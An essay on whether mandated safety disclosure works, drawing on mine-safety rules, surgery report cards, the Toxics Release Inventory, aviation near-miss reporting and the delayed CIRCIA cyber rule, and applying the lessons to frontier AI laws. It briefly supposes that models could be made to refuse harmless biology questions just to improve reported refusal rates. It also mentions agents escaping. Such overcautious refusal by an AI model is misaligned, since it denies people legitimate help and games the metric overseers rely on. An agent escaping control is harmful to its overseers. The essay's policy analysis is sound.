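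The mine-safety disclosure duty is the most encouraging precedent for AI, and it suggests an inexpensive reform. Ordinary securities law requires a listed developer to disclose a dangerous test result only if it matters to investors, but the mine-safety duty has no such condition. Congress could similarly require listed developers to include their safety incidents and audit findings in their annual reports, whether or not they think shareholders would care. Like the mine-safety duty, this requirement would not cover private companies.

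### Better figures without better results

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. A surgeon can lower their death rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. If a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 1 per cent risk of dying and 20 with a 10 per cent risk, the expected death rate is 2.8 per cent. Refusing half of the high-risk patients lowers it to 2 per cent, though the surgery is no safer. The states adjusted the figures for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of danger that the adjustment leaves out.

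*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) tested whether this happened. It used national records of elderly patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme, to compare the two states with others that published no report cards. It included everyone who had a heart attack, even those who never had surgery, so patients whom surgeons turned away stayed in the data. The report cards led hospitals to select healthier patients for surgery, but they also made sicker patients more likely to reach the hospitals best able to treat them. On balance, costs rose and health got worse, particularly for the sickest. The study covers only the first few years, and surgeons and officials may have adapted later.

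AI developers could improve their figures in a similar way. If a law made them publish how often their models refuse dangerous questions about biology, they could most easily score well by making the models refuse harmless questions too. Students would lose a useful tutor, and the models might be no harder for a determined attacker to trick. Officials could discourage this by also asking how often the models refuse harmless questions.

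A company can report a wrong number. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported emissions fell steeply, and supporters of disclosure often cite the inventory as a success. But the factories supply the figures themselves and may estimate them instead of measuring.

Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked the reports in two ways. First they compared them with readings from the government's air monitors, and found that large reported drops didn't always show up in the air. Then they looked at the first digit of each reported number. In many natural sets of data, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d follows Benford's law:

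share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30 per cent of numbers should start with a 1 and under 5 per cent with a 9. The monitors' readings roughly followed this pattern, but the factories' reports for lead and nitric acid did not.

Neither test proves that anyone lied. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other factories, and an honest engineer's rounded estimates can violate Benford's law. But a regulator with only the factories' reports would have seen the steep fall and had no reason to doubt it.

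### Reports that nobody uses

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2011) make a much broader attack in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They argue that legislators choose disclosure because it is cheap and hardly anyone objects to it, but that it seldom works. By their account, most people don't read the disclosures, those who try often can't understand them, and each new notice competes with hundreds of others for attention. Few people finish a complete notice, but simplifying it leaves out important information.

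Much of the evidence supports critics of mandatory disclosure. Ho and colleagues cite one study in which report cards led patients to choose better nursing homes, but the effect was "minimal", and another in which school grades moved house prices only briefly. Restaurant grades were thought to be the exception, and even the critics Ben-Shahar and Schneider had called them an "emblem of simplification".

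However, the critique is about disclosure meant to help ordinary people make a choice. Hardly anyone expects the public to read a 200-page system card before using a chatbot. The intended readers are officials, researchers, journalists and large customers, who read such documents as part of their jobs. The critique applies much better to the idea that reports will discipline developers through consumers' choices.

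### How pilots came to report their mistakes

In December 1974, an airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident in the same place. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since collected more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes the names before analysts share what they have learned.

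The reporter also gets some protection. If a pilot breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or a suspension, though it can still record the violation. The protection applies only if the pilot did not act deliberately, commit a crime or have an accident, and had not broken the rules in the previous five years.

Wei and Heim call this the gold standard for a voluntary system run by a non-regulator. It works alongside a requirement that operators notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents. The board investigates but has no power to punish either, and Wei and Heim note that companies have a reason to take part in its investigations because they learn the findings.

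Nobody has measured how many crashes the reports prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved in the same years, and there is no similar national population of pilots without such a system to compare against. Because the reports are voluntary, a rise in their number may reflect more danger or just more willingness to report. The system does show that people will report their own mistakes in very large numbers if the recipient can't punish them.

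Aviation's reporting system protects the individual who reports but gives the airline no immunity. A similar system for AI could protect an engineer who reports a near miss without shielding the company. Anonymity would be harder to keep, though, because a description of a strange event in a training run might fit only one team.

### The cyber-incident law that still isn't in force

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) shows how long a federal mandate can take to start. Congress passed it after major attacks such as those on SolarWinds, a software company, and the Colonial Pipeline, and President Biden signed it on 15 March 2022. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has issued a rule defining who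 must report and which incidents count.

Congress gave CISA two years to propose a cyber incident reporting rule and another 18 months to finish it, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published its proposal in April 2024. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* gives the agency's estimate that the rule would cover 316,244 organisations. According to the copy of Wiley's alert on Mondaq, companies complained that the rule would cover too many organisations, overwhelm CISA with reports of minor incidents, and overlap with other federal duties.

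CISA then repeatedly missed its target dates for the rule. The statutory deadline was October 2025, but in August 2025 the agency postponed the rule until May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). It planned public meetings for the spring but postponed them when its parent department partly shut down for lack of funding. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported a new target of September 2026. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026.

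The CIRCIA reporting mandate had still not taken effect on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). More than four and a half years after the president signed the law, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

An AI law should be easier to put into effect than CIRCIA, since it would cover perhaps a dozen companies instead of 300,000. But Congress would still have to choose between defining an incident in the statute and leaving the definition to an agency. California put the definition in its statute, so the duty to report began quickly, but the definition is narrow and the state's emergency office can't widen it. CIRCIA gives the agency time to get the definition right, but there is no duty to report in the meantime. New York's law, which defines an incident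 in the statute and lets an office add requirements, looks better than either.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The mandates with the best evidence behind them shared three features: readers could compare one company's figures with another's, they could act on a bad figure, and someone outside the company checked the facts.

Frontier AI mostly lacks comparable figures. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require risk evaluations, public reports and yearly audits. Khan (2026) objected in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the field has no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Even tests of whether a model can help with weapons lack an agreed method. A letter grade for AI models would therefore be premature, whereas county inspectors already knew how to measure refrigerator temperatures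 when they began giving kitchens letter grades.

A standard reporting format is more realistic than a standard score. Khan considers public reports the part of the blueprint closest to ready, because legislators can copy the headings from California's law, the EU's code and the reports that companies already publish. They would still have to specify what goes under each heading and in how much detail, and name someone to settle disputes over redactions. If developers also had to publish the conditions of each test, readers could at least compare results when two companies used the same test.

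Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so a few competent officials could read everything the companies file. But those officials also need the power to act on what they read. A diner who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant window can eat elsewhere. Most people at risk from AI aren't customers and can't protect themselves this way, so officials have to act on their behalf. The European Commission has the power to do so, but California's emergency office mostly doesn't.

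Independent checks are the weakest of the three. Restaurants and mines both had government inspectors, who visited whether or not the owner had anything to report. The yearly audit in OpenAI's blueprint would test whether a company had followed its own framework but, as Khan notes, not whether its report was complete or its redactions were justified. She suggests that, with so few laboratories, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors.

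It would be very hard to prove that even a good AI reporting law works, because the events it is meant to prevent are so rare. While designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, Ho and colleagues found that hospital admissions varied too much by chance to reveal even a 20 per cent improvement. A law's effect on AI catastrophes would be far harder to detect. Suppose a law halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without one rises from 82 per cent to 90 per cent, so a decade without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence of whether the law had worked.

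A law that covers every leading developer would also leave no similar companies to serve as a comparison group. The studies of restaurants and mines depended on thousands of sites, some covered by the rule and some not.

Officials will have to judge the law by things that happen more often. They could measure how many days a company takes to notice that an agent has escaped, how often auditors find incidents in the logs that the company should have reported, and how often outside testers' results differ from the developer's. These would be better measures than the number of incident reports, which is a poor choice for the same reason as in aviation.
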